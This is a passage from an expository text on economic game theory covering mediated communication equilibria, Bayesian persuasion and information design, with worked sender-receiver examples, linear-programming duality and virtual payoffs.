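Two constraints limit x and y. Type L gets 6(1 − y) from the truth and 4x + 6(1 − x) from lying, so it is honest only if x ≥ 3y. The receiver accepts j2 only if 1 − y ≤ 2(1 − x), or equivalently x ≤ (1 + y)/2. If x were higher, the recommendation j2 would be too strong a sign of type L, and the receiver would switch to j1. Raising y raises this upper limit on x, so the best choice makes both conditions hold with equality. The solution is x = 3/5 and y = 1/5, which is device 6 and gives a payoff of 4.8.

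To confirm that no other device does better, including those that sometimes recommend the wrong action, let S be the amount that type L would lose by lying, and let T = 2a2 − b2 be the amount the receiver would lose by playing j1 when told j2. For every device, with the sender honest and the receiver obedient, the receiver's payoff equals

24/5 − (3/10)S − (4/5)T − (9/5)(a1 + b3).

In a communication equilibrium, S, T, a1 and b3 are all at least zero, so the payoff can't exceed 24/5, or 4.8. It reaches 4.8 only if all four are zero, and device 6 is the only device that makes them all zero. Type L's honesty constraint therefore binds, meaning that type L expects 4.8 from either report.

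The weights 3/10 and 4/5 are shadow prices. If type L stayed honest even when lying would gain it a small amount e, the mediator could raise the receiver's payoff by 0.3e. Full information would give the receiver 6, so the best mediator delivers 0.8 of the possible gain of 2 over silence. Under device 6, the receiver learns the type 40 percent of the time, and otherwise hears "j2" and puts probability 1/3 on H.

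### What payoffs and beliefs leave out

Economists often describe equilibria by their payoffs, which are easier to draw than a table of probabilities. Milchtaich (2014), in *Implementability of Correlated and Communication Equilibrium Outcomes in Incomplete Information Games*, points out that the distribution of types and actions determines the players' expected payoffs, but that different distributions can give the same payoffs. The payoff sets are projections of the outcome set.

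The receiver's best device, for example, gives the two sender types payoffs of (2.4, 4.8), in the middle of the pentagon. A mediator could produce the same pair of payoffs by drawing device 1 with probability 8/35, device 3 with probability 9/35 and device 4 with probability 18/35, but the receiver would then get only 4. The sender's payoffs alone therefore don't determine whether mediation helps the receiver a great deal or not at all.

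Averaging over the sender's types gives another projection, the pairs of ex-ante payoffs for sender and receiver. In the Forges game these form a quadrilateral with corners (3, 4), (4, 4), (4, 4.5) and (3.6, 4.8). The two players disagree only along the edge between the last two corners, where moving from device 2 to device 6 lowers the sender's payoff by 0.4 and raises the receiver's by 0.3. But these averages don't show the conflict between the sender's types. Devices 2 and 3 both give the sender 4 on average, but type H prefers device 3 and type L prefers device 2.

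When the sender's payoff depends only on the action, all its types must get the same expected payoff, since a type that got less could copy the report of one that got more. In an example from Koessler and Skreta with two types and three actions, the possible pairs of interim payoffs therefore form the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

The distribution of the receiver's posteriors is a third way to summarise an equilibrium, and the most natural for comparison with persuasion. Devices 3 and 4 both leave the receiver with beliefs of 1/3 and 2/3, each half the time. At 1/3 the receiver is indifferent between j1 and j2. In that case device 3 always chooses j2, while device 4 chooses j1 one time in three. The receiver gets the same payoff under both devices, but the sender does not. Devices 2 and 5 differ in the same way, and both leave the receiver with beliefs of 1/3 and 1. Beliefs alone therefore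 don't determine the outcome when the receiver is indifferent. The outcome also doesn't determine the beliefs if the mediator tells the receiver more than it needs to know, as when messages moved the receiver's belief to 0.4 or 0.6 and it played j2 in both cases.

### What honesty costs the sender

Honesty costs the sender nothing on average in the Forges game, but Salamanca Lugo gives an example where it is expensive. A financial analyst knows whether the market is favourable (type H) or not (type L), and an investor chooses among three portfolios:

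| Investor's choice | If the analyst is type H | If the analyst is type L |
|---|---|---|
| j1 | 1, 3 | −1, −3 |
| j2 | 3, 1 | 2, −1 |
| j3 | −5, −3 | 0, 0 |

Both types of analyst like j2 best. The investor chooses j3 if it believes the probability of a favourable market is below 1/5, j2 if between 1/5 and 1/2, and j1 if above 1/2. With a prior of 1/10 and no communication, the investor chooses j3 and the analyst's expected payoff is −0.5.

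The analyst would like the mediator to recommend j2 whenever the market is favourable and sometimes when it isn't, but type L would then always claim to be type H. After the report "H", the best device recommends j1 to the investor with probability 10/19 and j2 with probability 9/19. After "L", it recommends j2 with probability 4/19 and j3 otherwise. Type H prefers j2 to j1, but the device sometimes recommends j1 to make the report "H" less attractive to type L, which loses 1 if the investor picks j1. With this device, type L gets 8/19 from either report, and the analyst's average is about 0.57, roughly half of the 1.1 it could get by commitment.

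Salamanca Lugo shows how to turn such a problem into one without honesty constraints. The shadow price of type L's honesty here is 9/19. One can drop the constraint by subtracting from type H's payoff for each action a multiple of type L's payoff from the same action. The multiple is the shadow price divided by the prior probability of H, or about 4.7 here. (Type L's payoffs are scaled up by a constant, which does not affect its preferences.) In these "virtual" payoffs, type H gets about 5.7 from j1 and −6.5 from j2, so it now appears to prefer j1, the portfolio that type L dislikes. Ordinary concavification of the virtual payoffs then gives the right answer, 0.57. The method requires the correct shadow price, which is the one that minimizes this answer.

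The outcome set is convex for any given prior, but the sender's best payoff need not be concave in the prior. In the example, the analyst's best payoff curves upwards below a prior of 1/5, rising from 0 at a prior of zero to about 0.57 at 1/10 and 2.2 at 1/5. An analyst facing a prior of 1/10 would therefore gain, on average, from a trustworthy public test that moved the prior to either 0 or 1/5 before the mediation began. Under persuasion such a test could never help, because the analyst could have built it into its own signal.

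The best device also needs three recommendations for two types, while an optimal persuasion signal never needs more recommendations than there are types. Salamanca Lugo proves that with a mediator and K types, the sender's optimum never needs more than K² recommendations, however many actions the receiver has. This limit is the number of constraints, which are K rows that must sum to one and K(K − 1) honesty inequalities. It can't be lowered in general, because in another of his examples, with two types and five actions, the unique optimum uses four recommendations. Two of these are extreme actions. The mediator recommends each with probability 1/21 for only one reported type, because the other type would get a very low payoff from it.

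### Larger games

For a single round of advice from a mediator, computation is easy. The linear program grows only with the square of the number of types and actions, and an ordinary computer can handle hundreds of each. Direct talk is much harder to analyse. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) proves that even approximating the sender's best cheap-talk payoff to within a certain constant is NP-hard, so no method could do it in polynomial time for all games unless P equals NP. Finding an equilibrium better than babbling is hard because the sender's unknown randomisation and the receiver's unknown responses are multiplied together. With a mediator, a single table replaces both, which keeps the problem linear.

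In sequential games, players move several times and learn as they go. The mediator can talk to them at every step, so a full plan would have to cover exponentially many message histories. Zhang and Sandholm (2022) show in *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* that a much smaller plan is enough. Equilibrium only requires that no player gains by deviating alone, so the plan can omit what happens after two players have deviated. A deviating player also needs only to stay silent or tell lies that the mediator cannot immediately detect. The resulting linear program is at most roughly quadratic in the size of the game tree, so an optimal communication equilibrium can be found in polynomial time.

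The same problem is NP-hard for the usual kinds of correlated equilibrium in sequential games, in which the mediator makes recommendations but doesn't pass information between players. Zhang and Sandholm attribute the difficulty to the mediator's memory. A mediator in a communication equilibrium remembers everything it has heard, while one in a correlated equilibrium acts as if it remembered only its exchange with the player it is now advising, and it is hard to compute the best strategy for a decision-maker that forgets. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025) reports that if the mediator hands out complete strategies before play begins, the best known method for deciding whether some equilibrium reaches a given payoff takes exponential time.

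In practice the advantage is smaller than the theory suggests, because a linear program that grows with the square of the game tree is still very large when the tree has a million positions. *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) compared two methods on 23 benchmark games, including small versions of poker, battleship and liar's dice. One method solved the linear program directly. The other used repeated play between a mediator, which chooses the device, and an opponent, which looks for a player who would gain by deviating. Each method had an hour to find a solution accurate to 1 percent of the payoff range. For communication equilibria, the linear program ran out of time in 11 games and the learning method in 6, all with more than 250,000 positions. In four of those six, the learning method did find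 an optimal extensive-form correlated equilibrium, which is supposedly harder to compute, in under eleven minutes.

Finding any communication equilibrium is easier than finding the best one. *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics* (Fujii, 2023) studies players who repeat a game with private information and adjust their behaviour to reduce their regret, defined as what they could have gained by lying to the mediator or disobeying it. Their average play converges to a communication equilibrium, and simulating the process efficiently computes an approximate one. This is little help by itself in a sender-receiver game, because babbling is already an equilibrium and the process need not lead to a better one.

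## From a mediator who must ask to a designer who already knows

In every device so far, the mediator had to ask the sender for its type. A diagnostic laboratory or a bank examiner is in a stronger position because it can base its message directly on the facts. Economists call the choice of a rule linking facts to messages information design. Bayesian persuasion is the simplest case, with a single receiver who initially knows only the prior. Nobody has to report anything, so the honesty constraints disappear and only the obedience constraints remain.

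### Obedience alone

*Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) sets out the general problem. Before the state is drawn, a designer commits to a rule that recommends an action to each player. The recommendations may depend on the state and on anything the players already know. The rule is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if no player, given its own information and its recommendation, expects to gain by choosing a different action. With one receiver who knows only the prior, this condition is the obedience half of the definition of communication equilibrium. By another version of the revelation principle, the Bayes correlated equilibria are exactly the decision rules that such a designer can bring about.

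The designer need not learn the state, as long as the rule can respond to it. For example, a doctor who orders a test may not know the patient's condition, but can choose how precisely the test reveals it.

In Bergemann and Morris's main example, a government wants a firm to invest and designs the information that the firm receives. The state is good or bad with equal probability. If the firm invests, it earns 0.55 in the good state and loses 1 in the bad one. If it doesn't invest, it gets 0. Let g and b be the probabilities that the government recommends investment in the good and the bad state. The firm follows a recommendation to invest if 0.55g ≥ b, and it then also follows a recommendation not to invest. The pairs (g, b) that meet this condition form a triangle. At one corner the firm learns nothing and never invests (g = b = 0), and at another it learns the state and invests only when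 it is good (g = 1, b = 0). The government prefers the third corner (g = 1, b = 0.55), where the firm invests 77.5 percent of the time.

Now suppose the government cannot examine the economy and has to ask an industry lobby that also wants investment in both states. The lobby will make whichever report leads to investment more often, so it will report honestly only if g = b. The only such point in the triangle is the corner where the firm never invests, so the government loses all the investment it could have induced by examining the economy itself.

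Bergemann and Morris also use information design as a metaphor, when no designer exists. An economist may know a game's payoffs but not what the players have learned about the state. The Bayes correlated equilibria then describe all the behaviour that could arise under any information the players might have.

### Three sets, one inside another

As already noted, every cheap-talk outcome is a communication equilibrium outcome. Every communication equilibrium outcome is also an information-design outcome, because it satisfies obedience, which is all that information design requires. Corrao and Dai (2023), in *Communication Protocols under Transparent Motives*, state the same nesting for the receiver's beliefs when the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's action.

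In the Forges game, both inclusions are strict. Direct talk produces one outcome, and a mediator who must ask can produce any mixture of the seven devices listed earlier. A designer is limited by which actions the receiver accepts, which are j1 when the receiver's belief in type H is from 0 to 1/3, j2 from 1/3 to 2/3, and j3 from 2/3 to 1. Each corner of the designer's set splits the prior between an interval endpoint below 1/2 and one above it, and pairs each endpoint with an action the receiver accepts there. There are nine corners, because the lower endpoint can be 0 with j1, 1/3 with j1, or 1/3 with j2, and the upper endpoint can be 2/3 with j2, 2/3 with j3, or 1 with j3.

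Three of them are devices 1, 2 and 3 from the earlier list, which are honest. The other six fail because type L would rather have the lottery meant for type H:

| If the type is H: j1, j2, j3 | If the type is L: j1, j2, j3 | Type H's payoff | Type L's payoff | Type L's payoff if it could pass for H | Sender's average | Receiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
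| 0, 0, 1 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 14/3 | 4/3 | 8/3 | 3 | 4 |
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1, 0, 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The first row is full disclosure. It gives the two sender types (4, 0) and the receiver 6, whereas a mediator who must ask can give the receiver at most 4.8. Type H's highest possible payoff also rises, from 10/3 to 5, when the designer already knows the type. Type L gets at least 4 in every communication equilibrium because it can lie about its type, but a designer who sees the type can give it 0.

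The sender's best average payoff stays at 4. Among obedient devices, only devices 2 and 3 and their mixtures reach it, and all of these are honest. In this game, verifying the sender's type is therefore worth nothing to the sender and up to 1.2 to the receiver.

### What the designer knows and what it has to ask

Bergemann and Morris classify designers by their access to the players' private information. An omniscient designer can condition its recommendations on that information directly. A designer with elicitation can use only what the players are willing to report. A designer without elicitation cannot ask, so it can only give each player a list of recommendations, one for each type the player might be.

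If the designer has no information of its own, these three cases correspond to three of the five solution concepts that Forges catalogued in 1993. *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) matches omniscience to the Bayesian solution, elicitation to communication equilibrium, and no elicitation to the strategic-form correlated equilibrium. The other two concepts have no natural interpretation as information design.

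In a sender-receiver game, the sender has all the private information about the state. For the Forges game, the Bayesian solution is therefore the set with nine corners, and communication equilibrium is the set with seven. A designer who can't question the sender has nothing to tell the receiver, so the receiver's belief stays at 1/2 and the receiver plays j2. The same distinctions apply when the receiver has private information, since a designer may or may not be able to question the receiver.

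Makris and Renou (2021), in *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games*, offer another way to connect the two kinds of designer. They treat the omniscient mediator as a metaphor and replace it with an ordinary mediator who hears from an extra "dummy" player. This player knows the state and has no reason to lie about it, so the mediator doesn't need to give it an incentive to be honest. The usual revelation principle then applies to the enlarged game. On this view, the mediator is equally powerful in both problems, and the problems differ in whether its informant cares about the receiver's decision.

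### Putting a price on honesty

Without honesty constraints, concavification solves the sender's problem using only the sender's payoff at each belief. With them, the method fails because changing the lottery for type H changes what type L could get by lying, so the designer can't judge each belief separately. Salamanca Lugo restores the method by including a penalty for lying in the sender's payoff. The analyst example above used a special case of his formula, and the general version follows from linear-programming duality.

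Let γ(k′ | k) ≥ 0 be a price on the constraint that type k must not gain by reporting k′. For every such constraint, add to the sender's ex-ante payoff the price times the amount that type k would lose by telling that lie:

Σ p(k) δ(j | k) U(k, j) + Σ γ(k′ | k) [Σ δ(j | k) U(k, j) − Σ δ(j | k′) U(k, j)].

The first sum runs over types and actions, the second over pairs of different types, and the sums in brackets over actions. Each probability δ(j | k) now appears in three places. It earns type k its own payoff, it makes type k less inclined to lie, and it makes other types more inclined to pass for k. Collecting these terms and dividing by p(k) gives the virtual utility

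W(k, j) = { [p(k) + Σ γ(k′ | k)] U(k, j) − Σ γ(k | k′) U(k′, j) } / p(k), where both sums run over the other types k′.

The whole expression then equals Σ p(k) δ(j | k) W(k, j), which is the sender's payoff in an ordinary persuasion problem with W in place of U.

If the device is honest, every bracket is at least zero, so the expression is at least as large as the sender's true payoff. The persuasion value computed with W is therefore an upper bound on what any communication equilibrium can give the sender, whatever the prices. Some prices give a tighter bound than others. By the strong duality theorem of linear programming, the lowest bound is exact:

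sender's best payoff with a mediator = minimum over γ ≥ 0 of the concavified virtual payoff at the prior.

At zero prices, W equals U and the bound is the ordinary persuasion value. The mediator's value therefore equals the persuasion value when zero prices minimize the bound, as they do in the Forges game at its prior of 1/2.

The subtracted term in W comes from the constraints that keep other types from imitating k. Because of it, a type that others want to imitate behaves as if it disliked the actions they like. The added term only scales up a type's own payoffs. Salamanca Lugo, following Myerson, says that one type "jeopardizes" another if the constraint that keeps the first from imitating the second has a positive multiplier.

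Duality also provides a test for a proposed device. According to the published version of Salamanca Lugo's paper, an honest and obedient device is optimal if and only if some set of prices meets two conditions. The device must solve the persuasion problem in virtual payoffs, and a price may be positive only if the type it applies to is indifferent between the truth and the lie.

### A job candidate who would lie

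Salamanca Lugo applies the method to a hiring game from a 1990 paper by Forges. A type L candidate is good at job 1 but prefers job 2, and a type H candidate is good at job 4 but prefers job 3. The employer can assign the candidate to one of the four jobs or not hire. Each cell gives the candidate's payoff first.

| Employer's decision | If the candidate is type H | If the candidate is type L |
|---|---|---|
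| Job 1 | 3, 0 | 6, 10 |
| Job 2 | 4, 4 | 10, 9 |
| No job | 0, 7 | 0, 7 |
| Job 3 | 10, 9 | 4, 4 |
| Job 4 | 6, 10 | 3, 0 |

As the probability the employer assigns to H rises from 0 to 1, its best decision changes from job 1 to job 2 at 1/5, to no job at 2/5, to job 3 at 3/5 and to job 4 at 4/5. Suppose the prior probability of H is 1/10. With no communication, the employer chooses job 1, and the candidate's expected payoff is 5.7.

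Direct talk raises this to 6. If the candidate reveals its type, type L gets job 1 and type H gets job 4. Each type then gets 6 and would get only 3 by lying. A single round of talk can't do better. Some message must leave the belief at 1/10 or lower, and the employer responds to it with job 1. Type L gets 6 from that message, so it must get exactly 6 from any other message it uses. No message that gives type L exactly 6 gives type H more than 3, so type H's best option is to identify itself.

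With commitment, the candidate could split the prior equally between beliefs 0 and 1/5. The employer would choose job 1 at belief 0 and job 2 at belief 1/5, so the candidate's average payoff would be (6 + 8.8)/2 = 7.4. This signal always recommends job 2 for type H and recommends it with probability 4/9 for type L. But a mediator who had to ask the candidate's type could not use it, because type L would get 10 by claiming to be H and about 7.8 by telling the truth.

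Type H has no wish to imitate L here, so only type L's honesty needs a price. The right price turns out to be 0.252. Type H's virtual payoff from each decision is its real payoff minus 2.52 times type L's, and type L's payoffs grow by a factor of 1.28:

| Employer's decision | Virtual payoff, type H | Virtual payoff, type L |
|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | −12.12 | 7.68 |
| Job 2 | −21.20 | 12.80 |
| No job | 0 | 0 |
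| Job 3 | −0.08 | 5.12 |
| Job 4 | −1.56 | 3.84 |

Job 2 is now by far the worst outcome for type H, although the real type H prefers it to job 1 and to no job. Recommending job 2 for H makes the report "H" too attractive to L.

The virtual payoff is 7.68 at belief 0, 6 at belief 1/5 (job 2) and 0.96 at belief 4/5 (job 3). These three points lie on a straight line, and the rest of the curve lies on or below it. At the prior of 1/10 the line's height is 6.84, so this is the candidate's best payoff with a mediator. Other prices give higher bounds, such as 7.4 at a price of zero and about 7.78 at a price of 0.5.

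The remaining step is to find the probabilities of the three beliefs. They must sum to one and average to the prior, which gives only two equations for three unknowns. The third equation comes from the positive price, which requires type L to be indifferent between honesty and lying. The solution puts probability 7/10 on belief 0, 7/30 on 1/5 and 1/15 on 4/5, and leads to this device:

| Report | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 | Payoff if truly H | Payoff if truly L |
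|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "H" | 0 | 7/15 | 8/15 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| "L" | 7/9 | 28/135 | 2/135 | 3.3 | 6.8 |

After "H", the mediator recommends job 3 slightly more than half the time, and type L earns only 4 from it. After "L", the mediator recommends job 3 about 1.5 percent of the time. Those rare cases keep the employer's belief at 4/5, where the employer is still willing to choose job 3 rather than job 4, which type H likes less.

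When the type can no longer be verified, the candidate's average payoff falls by 0.56. Type L's payoff drops from about 7.8 to 6.8, but type H's rises from 4 to 7.2, so a candidate who already knew it was type H would much prefer the mediator who has to ask.

For priors between 1/5 and 4/5, the candidate's average payoff is 8.8 whether the designer already knows the candidate's type or must rely on an honest report. At a prior of 1/2, the designer's messages move the employer's belief to 1/5 or 4/5 with equal probability. Type L then usually gets job 2 and type H usually gets job 3, and neither type would gain by posing as the other. Without communication, the employer would hire nobody.

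Salamanca Lugo finds the same pattern in a family of games with two types and actions in a fixed order. The receiver wants the highest action for type H and the lowest for type L, and each sender type has a favourite action somewhere on the scale. If the receiver's uninformed choice lies between the two favourites, the types want to move it in opposite directions, and both would already report truthfully under the optimal persuasion signal. If the choice lies below both favourites, both types want the receiver to think H more likely. Type L would then imitate H, so the sender has to deter it by making the report "H" sometimes lead to the highest action, which hurts type L.

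### More messages and a kinked value

The hiring device uses three recommendations for two types, within the K² limit given earlier. That limit does not depend on the games' many obedience constraints.

The proof takes an optimal device and multiplies all the probabilities of a given recommendation, one for each type, by the same factor. This leaves the receiver's belief after that recommendation unchanged, so the receiver still obeys. The factors then only have to keep each type's probabilities summing to one and keep the types honest. Choosing them is a linear program, which has a solution with no more positive factors than conditions, and the mediator can drop the recommendations whose factors are zero. If at most m honesty constraints can bind, the limit on the number of recommendations falls to K + m. In the hiring game with a prior of 1/10, this limit is 2 + 1 = 3, the number that the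 device uses.

The truth-telling constraints also explain why the sender's best payoff need not be concave in the prior. Under persuasion, concavifying a single payoff curve gives the sender's best payoff at every prior. With a mediator, the curve changes with the prior, because the virtual payoffs depend on the prior and on the multipliers of the truth-telling constraints. In the hiring game, the candidate's best payoff is 6 at a prior of 0 and 8.8 at 1/5, but only 6.84 at 1/10, below the average of 7.4. A public test would help here, as it did in the analyst example. The mediator can't imitate the test because it has only the type the candidate reports.

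The sender's best payoff can even jump. In another of Salamanca Lugo's examples, the receiver has five actions, numbered 1 to 5, and the same preferences over them as the employer has over job 1, job 2, no job, job 3 and job 4, respectively. The sender's payoffs from actions 1 to 5 are 2, 5, 9, 10 and 8 for type H, and 1, 3, 6, 4 and 1 for type L.

If the prior is just below 1/5, the receiver follows a recommendation to take any action above 1 only if the mediator recommends that action more often for H than for L. Claiming to be H then makes every such action more likely, and type L prefers actions 2, 3 and 4 to action 1, so to keep L honest the mediator can recommend only the two extreme actions, between which L is indifferent. The sender's best payoff is then about 2.4. At a prior of exactly 1/5, the uninformed receiver is willing to take action 2 for both types, and the sender gets 3.4.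 Under persuasion, the sender gets about 4.1 on both sides of the threshold.

### A report that somebody may tamper with

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models an institution that sometimes gives in to pressure, a case between a designer who sees the facts and a sender who merely talks. The sender announces an official reporting rule. With probability χ the institution is independent and follows the rule. Otherwise, the sender sees the state and chooses the message. The receiver can't tell which has happened. The model reduces to Bayesian persuasion at χ = 1 and to cheap talk at χ = 0.

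In their example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible and asks the central bank for a report. The economy is good or bad with equal probability. The firm can invest 0, 1 or 2. Investing 2 earns the firm 1 in a good economy and −1 in a bad one, and investing 1 earns it 3/4 or −1/4. The firm invests 1 if it believes the probability of a good economy is at least 1/4, and 2 if it believes the probability is at least 3/4. The leader's payoff is the amount invested.

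With a fully independent bank, the leader splits the prior into beliefs 1/4 and 3/4, and the firm invests 1.5 on average. If χ = 2/3, the same report fails because the leader always sends the good message when it can interfere, so the firm discounts that message. The leader then does best to order a fully revealing report. The firm receives the good message whenever the economy is good (probability 1/2) and when the economy is bad but the leader has interfered (probability 1/6). Its belief after this message is exactly 3/4, so it invests 2, and average investment is 4/3.

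If independence falls any further, even the most informative report possible leaves that belief below 3/4, and investment drops immediately to 1, its level without information. The leader's payoff is 2χ for χ between 2/3 and 3/4, and 1.5 for χ above 3/4. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that whenever commitment has any value to the sender, such a sudden drop occurs at some prior and some level of credibility, though rarely at exactly χ = 1.

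The firm can do better when the bank is weaker. Its expected profit is 1/4 with a fully independent bank, the same as with no report, but 1/3 when χ = 2/3. When the bank is weaker, the leader has to let it deliver more bad news so that the firm will believe the good news.

The general solution uses a modified concavification. When the sender interferes, it sends only messages that give it the highest available payoff. These top messages must therefore all give the same payoff, as in cheap talk when the sender doesn't care about the state. Other messages come only from the official rule. Their payoff may be lower but not higher, because an interfering sender would switch to any message with a higher payoff. Lipnowski and colleagues therefore cap the payoff curve at the top messages' payoff before concavifying it. The sender's value is the highest weighted average of the top messages' payoff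 and the concavified curve, among those where top messages are frequent enough in each state to cover all the cases of interference.

A mediator who had to ask this leader about the economy would achieve nothing. The firm invests more only when it is more optimistic, so the report "good" would lead to more investment than "bad", and the leader would always report "good". A bank that sees the truth two times in three is therefore much more useful here than a perfectly reliable mediator who has to ask. Corrao and Dai prove more generally that with two states, a mediator can't improve on cheap talk if the sender's payoff always moves in the same direction as the receiver's belief.

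### A mediator who can impose costs

A mediator can also gain power by attaching penalties to reports. *Money Burning Improves Mediated Communication* (Liu and Yu, 2026) lets the mediator destroy some of the sender's money, up to a budget C, according to a rule that both players know. The receiver sees how much was burned before choosing an action. The sender's payoff is a value that depends only on the receiver's action, minus the amount burned.

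In one example, a salesman earns 1 if a consumer buys. The consumer buys if they think the product is at least 1/2 likely to be high quality, and the prior probability of high quality is 1/3. Direct talk and ordinary mediation both give the salesman nothing, because every type would make whichever report leads to more sales. Persuasion would give him an expected payoff of 2/3.

With a budget of 2, the following device works. After the report "high", with probability 2/3 the mediator recommends buying and burns nothing. Otherwise it burns 2, so the consumer knows the quality is high and buys. After "low", it recommends buying with probability 1/3, also without burning, and otherwise reveals that the quality is low. A recommendation to buy without burning is equally likely to follow either report, so the consumer is willing to follow it. The salesman's expected payoff is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (1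 − 2) = 1/3 from reporting "high" and also 1/3 from reporting "low", so he is willing to be honest. Even after subtracting what is burned, his payoff is higher than it would be without burning.

The salesman could not gain by burning money voluntarily. To convince the consumer, a message must cost enough to stop the low type from sending it, and that cost takes away the whole gain from the sale. The mediator can instead burn money after only some "high" reports. The salesman then reports honestly, so the mediator can make the sale after other "high" reports without burning money.

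At this prior the salesman's payoff is (C − 1)/(2C − 1) for budgets above 1 and zero for smaller ones. It approaches 1/2 as the budget grows, because a larger penalty can be imposed less often and so destroys less on average. Liu and Yu show that with an unlimited budget, the sender's value is the highest payoff that a persuasion signal can guarantee to the sender's worst-off type. The salesman's best persuasion signal gives the high type 1 and the low type 1/2, and the threat of burning lowers the high type's payoff to 1/2.

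Their formula for the value is again a minimum, over multipliers on the honesty constraints, of a concavified payoff. Here the multipliers can give a belief a negative weight. At such a belief, the sender's loss raises the total because it deters lies, so the mediator burns the full budget. In the example with C = 2, the mediator burns money only when the consumer is certain of high quality.

Once the budget exceeds the gap between the sender's best and worst payoffs from the receiver's actions, a larger budget strictly helps the sender for almost all receiver preferences, unless the sender's value is no higher than under cheap talk. But even unlimited burning matches persuasion only in games where cheap talk already does. The general results depend on every sender type ranking the receiver's actions in the same way. Liu and Yu give an example where this assumption fails and burning money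 doesn't make communication credible.

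## When the sender's payoff ignores the state: beliefs and bounds

The salesman and the country's leader in the last examples have transparent motives, meaning that their payoffs depend only on the receiver's action and not on the state. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) adds the examples of politicians who want to win elections and lawyers who want favourable rulings. For such senders, two questions that earlier sections settled only for particular games have general answers. A mediator can give the sender its persuasion payoff only if direct talk can too. A mediator typically improves on direct talk only if some changes in the receiver's belief help the sender while larger changes in the same direction hurt it.

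### Honesty as zero covariance

A sender with transparent motives is honest, as already noted, only if all reports give it the same expected payoff. Corrao and Dai translate this condition into the receiver's beliefs. Each message from the mediator leaves the receiver with a posterior q and gives the sender an expected payoff v from the receiver's response. An outcome then yields a probability distribution over pairs (q, v). Including v deals with the problem that beliefs alone don't determine payoffs when the receiver is indifferent. Every communication equilibrium yields a distribution with three properties:

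- The posteriors average to the prior, so E[q] = p.
- Each v is a payoff that the sender can get when the receiver best-responds to q. If several actions tie, v can be any average of the sender's payoffs from them.
- The sender's payoff has zero covariance with the probability of each type, so Cov[v, q(k)] = 0 for every k.

Conversely, for any distribution with these properties, some communication equilibrium gives the sender the same expected payoff.

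The first two properties are Bayes plausibility and obedience, and the third is honesty. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a pair (q, v) when the type is k equals its overall probability times q(k)/p(k). Type k therefore expects E[v q(k)]/p(k). Since q(k) averages to p(k),

Cov[v, q(k)] = E[v q(k)] − p(k) E[v] = p(k) (E[v | k] − E[v]).

The covariance is positive if reporting k gives the sender a higher payoff than average and negative if it gives a lower one. It is zero for every k exactly when all reports give the same payoff.

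In cheap talk, the sender chooses the message, so every message it uses must give it the same payoff, and the third condition becomes Var[v] = 0. Under persuasion, the sender makes no report, so the third condition does not apply.

The law of total variance shows what the mediator gains by this:

Var[v] = Var(E[v | k]) + E(Var[v | k]).

The first term on the right measures how much the expected payoff differs between types, and the second measures how much the payoff varies, on average, for a given type. Persuasion restricts neither term, while cheap talk requires both to be zero. Mediation requires only the first to be zero, so the mediator may expose the sender to risk as long as every report has the same expected payoff.

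### Three buyers on a platform

Corrao and Dai illustrate this with a seller who lists a product on an online platform with three buyers. The product suits the first two buyers in state 0 and only the third in state 1. It is worth 1 to a buyer it suits and nothing to the others, and its price is 1/3. The seller knows the state and wants to sell as many units as possible. The platform takes the seller's report and posts a public message, so all the buyers share a belief q that the state is 1.

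The first two buyers buy if q is at most 2/3, and the third buys if q is at least 1/3. The seller sells two units when q is below 1/3, three when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and one when it is above 2/3. If the prior p is between 1/3 and 2/3, everyone buys and the seller has no need to communicate. Suppose instead that p is below 1/3, so that without communication the third buyer does not buy.

Direct talk can't change the seller's payoff. Some message must leave the belief at p or lower, and the seller then sells two units. Every other message the seller uses must therefore also give the seller a payoff of 2.

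With persuasion, the seller can split the prior into a belief of 1/3 with probability 3p and a belief of 0 otherwise. At 1/3 the third buyer is just willing to buy, so the seller's expected sales are 2 + 3p. Sales are higher at the higher belief, so the covariance between belief and sales is positive. If the platform had to rely on the seller's report of the state, the seller would always report state 1.

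The platform can remove this temptation by sometimes revealing that the state is 1, which drives away the first two buyers. Let b be the probability that the belief is 1/3 and c the probability that it is 1, with the belief at 0 otherwise. Subtracting 2 from sales does not affect the covariance, so the two conditions are

b/3 + c = p,

b(1/3 − p) − c(1 − p) = 0.

The solution is b = 3p(1 − p)/(2 − 4p) and c = p(1 − 3p)/(2 − 4p). Expected sales are 2 + b − c, which simplifies to 2 + p/(1 − 2p). At a prior of 1/6, the numbers are as follows:

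| Buyers' belief in state 1 | Units sold | Probability with a mediator | Probability under persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 0.3125 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Expected sales | | 2.25 | 2.5 |

If the seller reports state 1, the platform moves the belief to 1/3 with probability 5/8 and reveals the state with probability 3/8. If the seller reports state 0, the platform moves the belief to 1/3 with probability 1/4 and otherwise reveals the state. Either report leads to expected sales of 2.25, so the seller has no reason to lie.

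No other device does better. For every belief q and every level of sales v that is possible at that belief,

v(1.5 − 3q) ≤ 3 − 4.5q.

With zero covariance, E[vq] = E[v]/6 at this prior, so the left side averages 1.5E[v] − 0.5E[v] = E[v]. The right side averages 3 − 0.75 = 2.25, so expected sales are at most 2.25. This is a belief version of the virtual payoffs that Salamanca Lugo uses. The factor 1.5 − 3q is negative when q is above 1/2, reflecting how poor sales at such beliefs help keep the seller honest.

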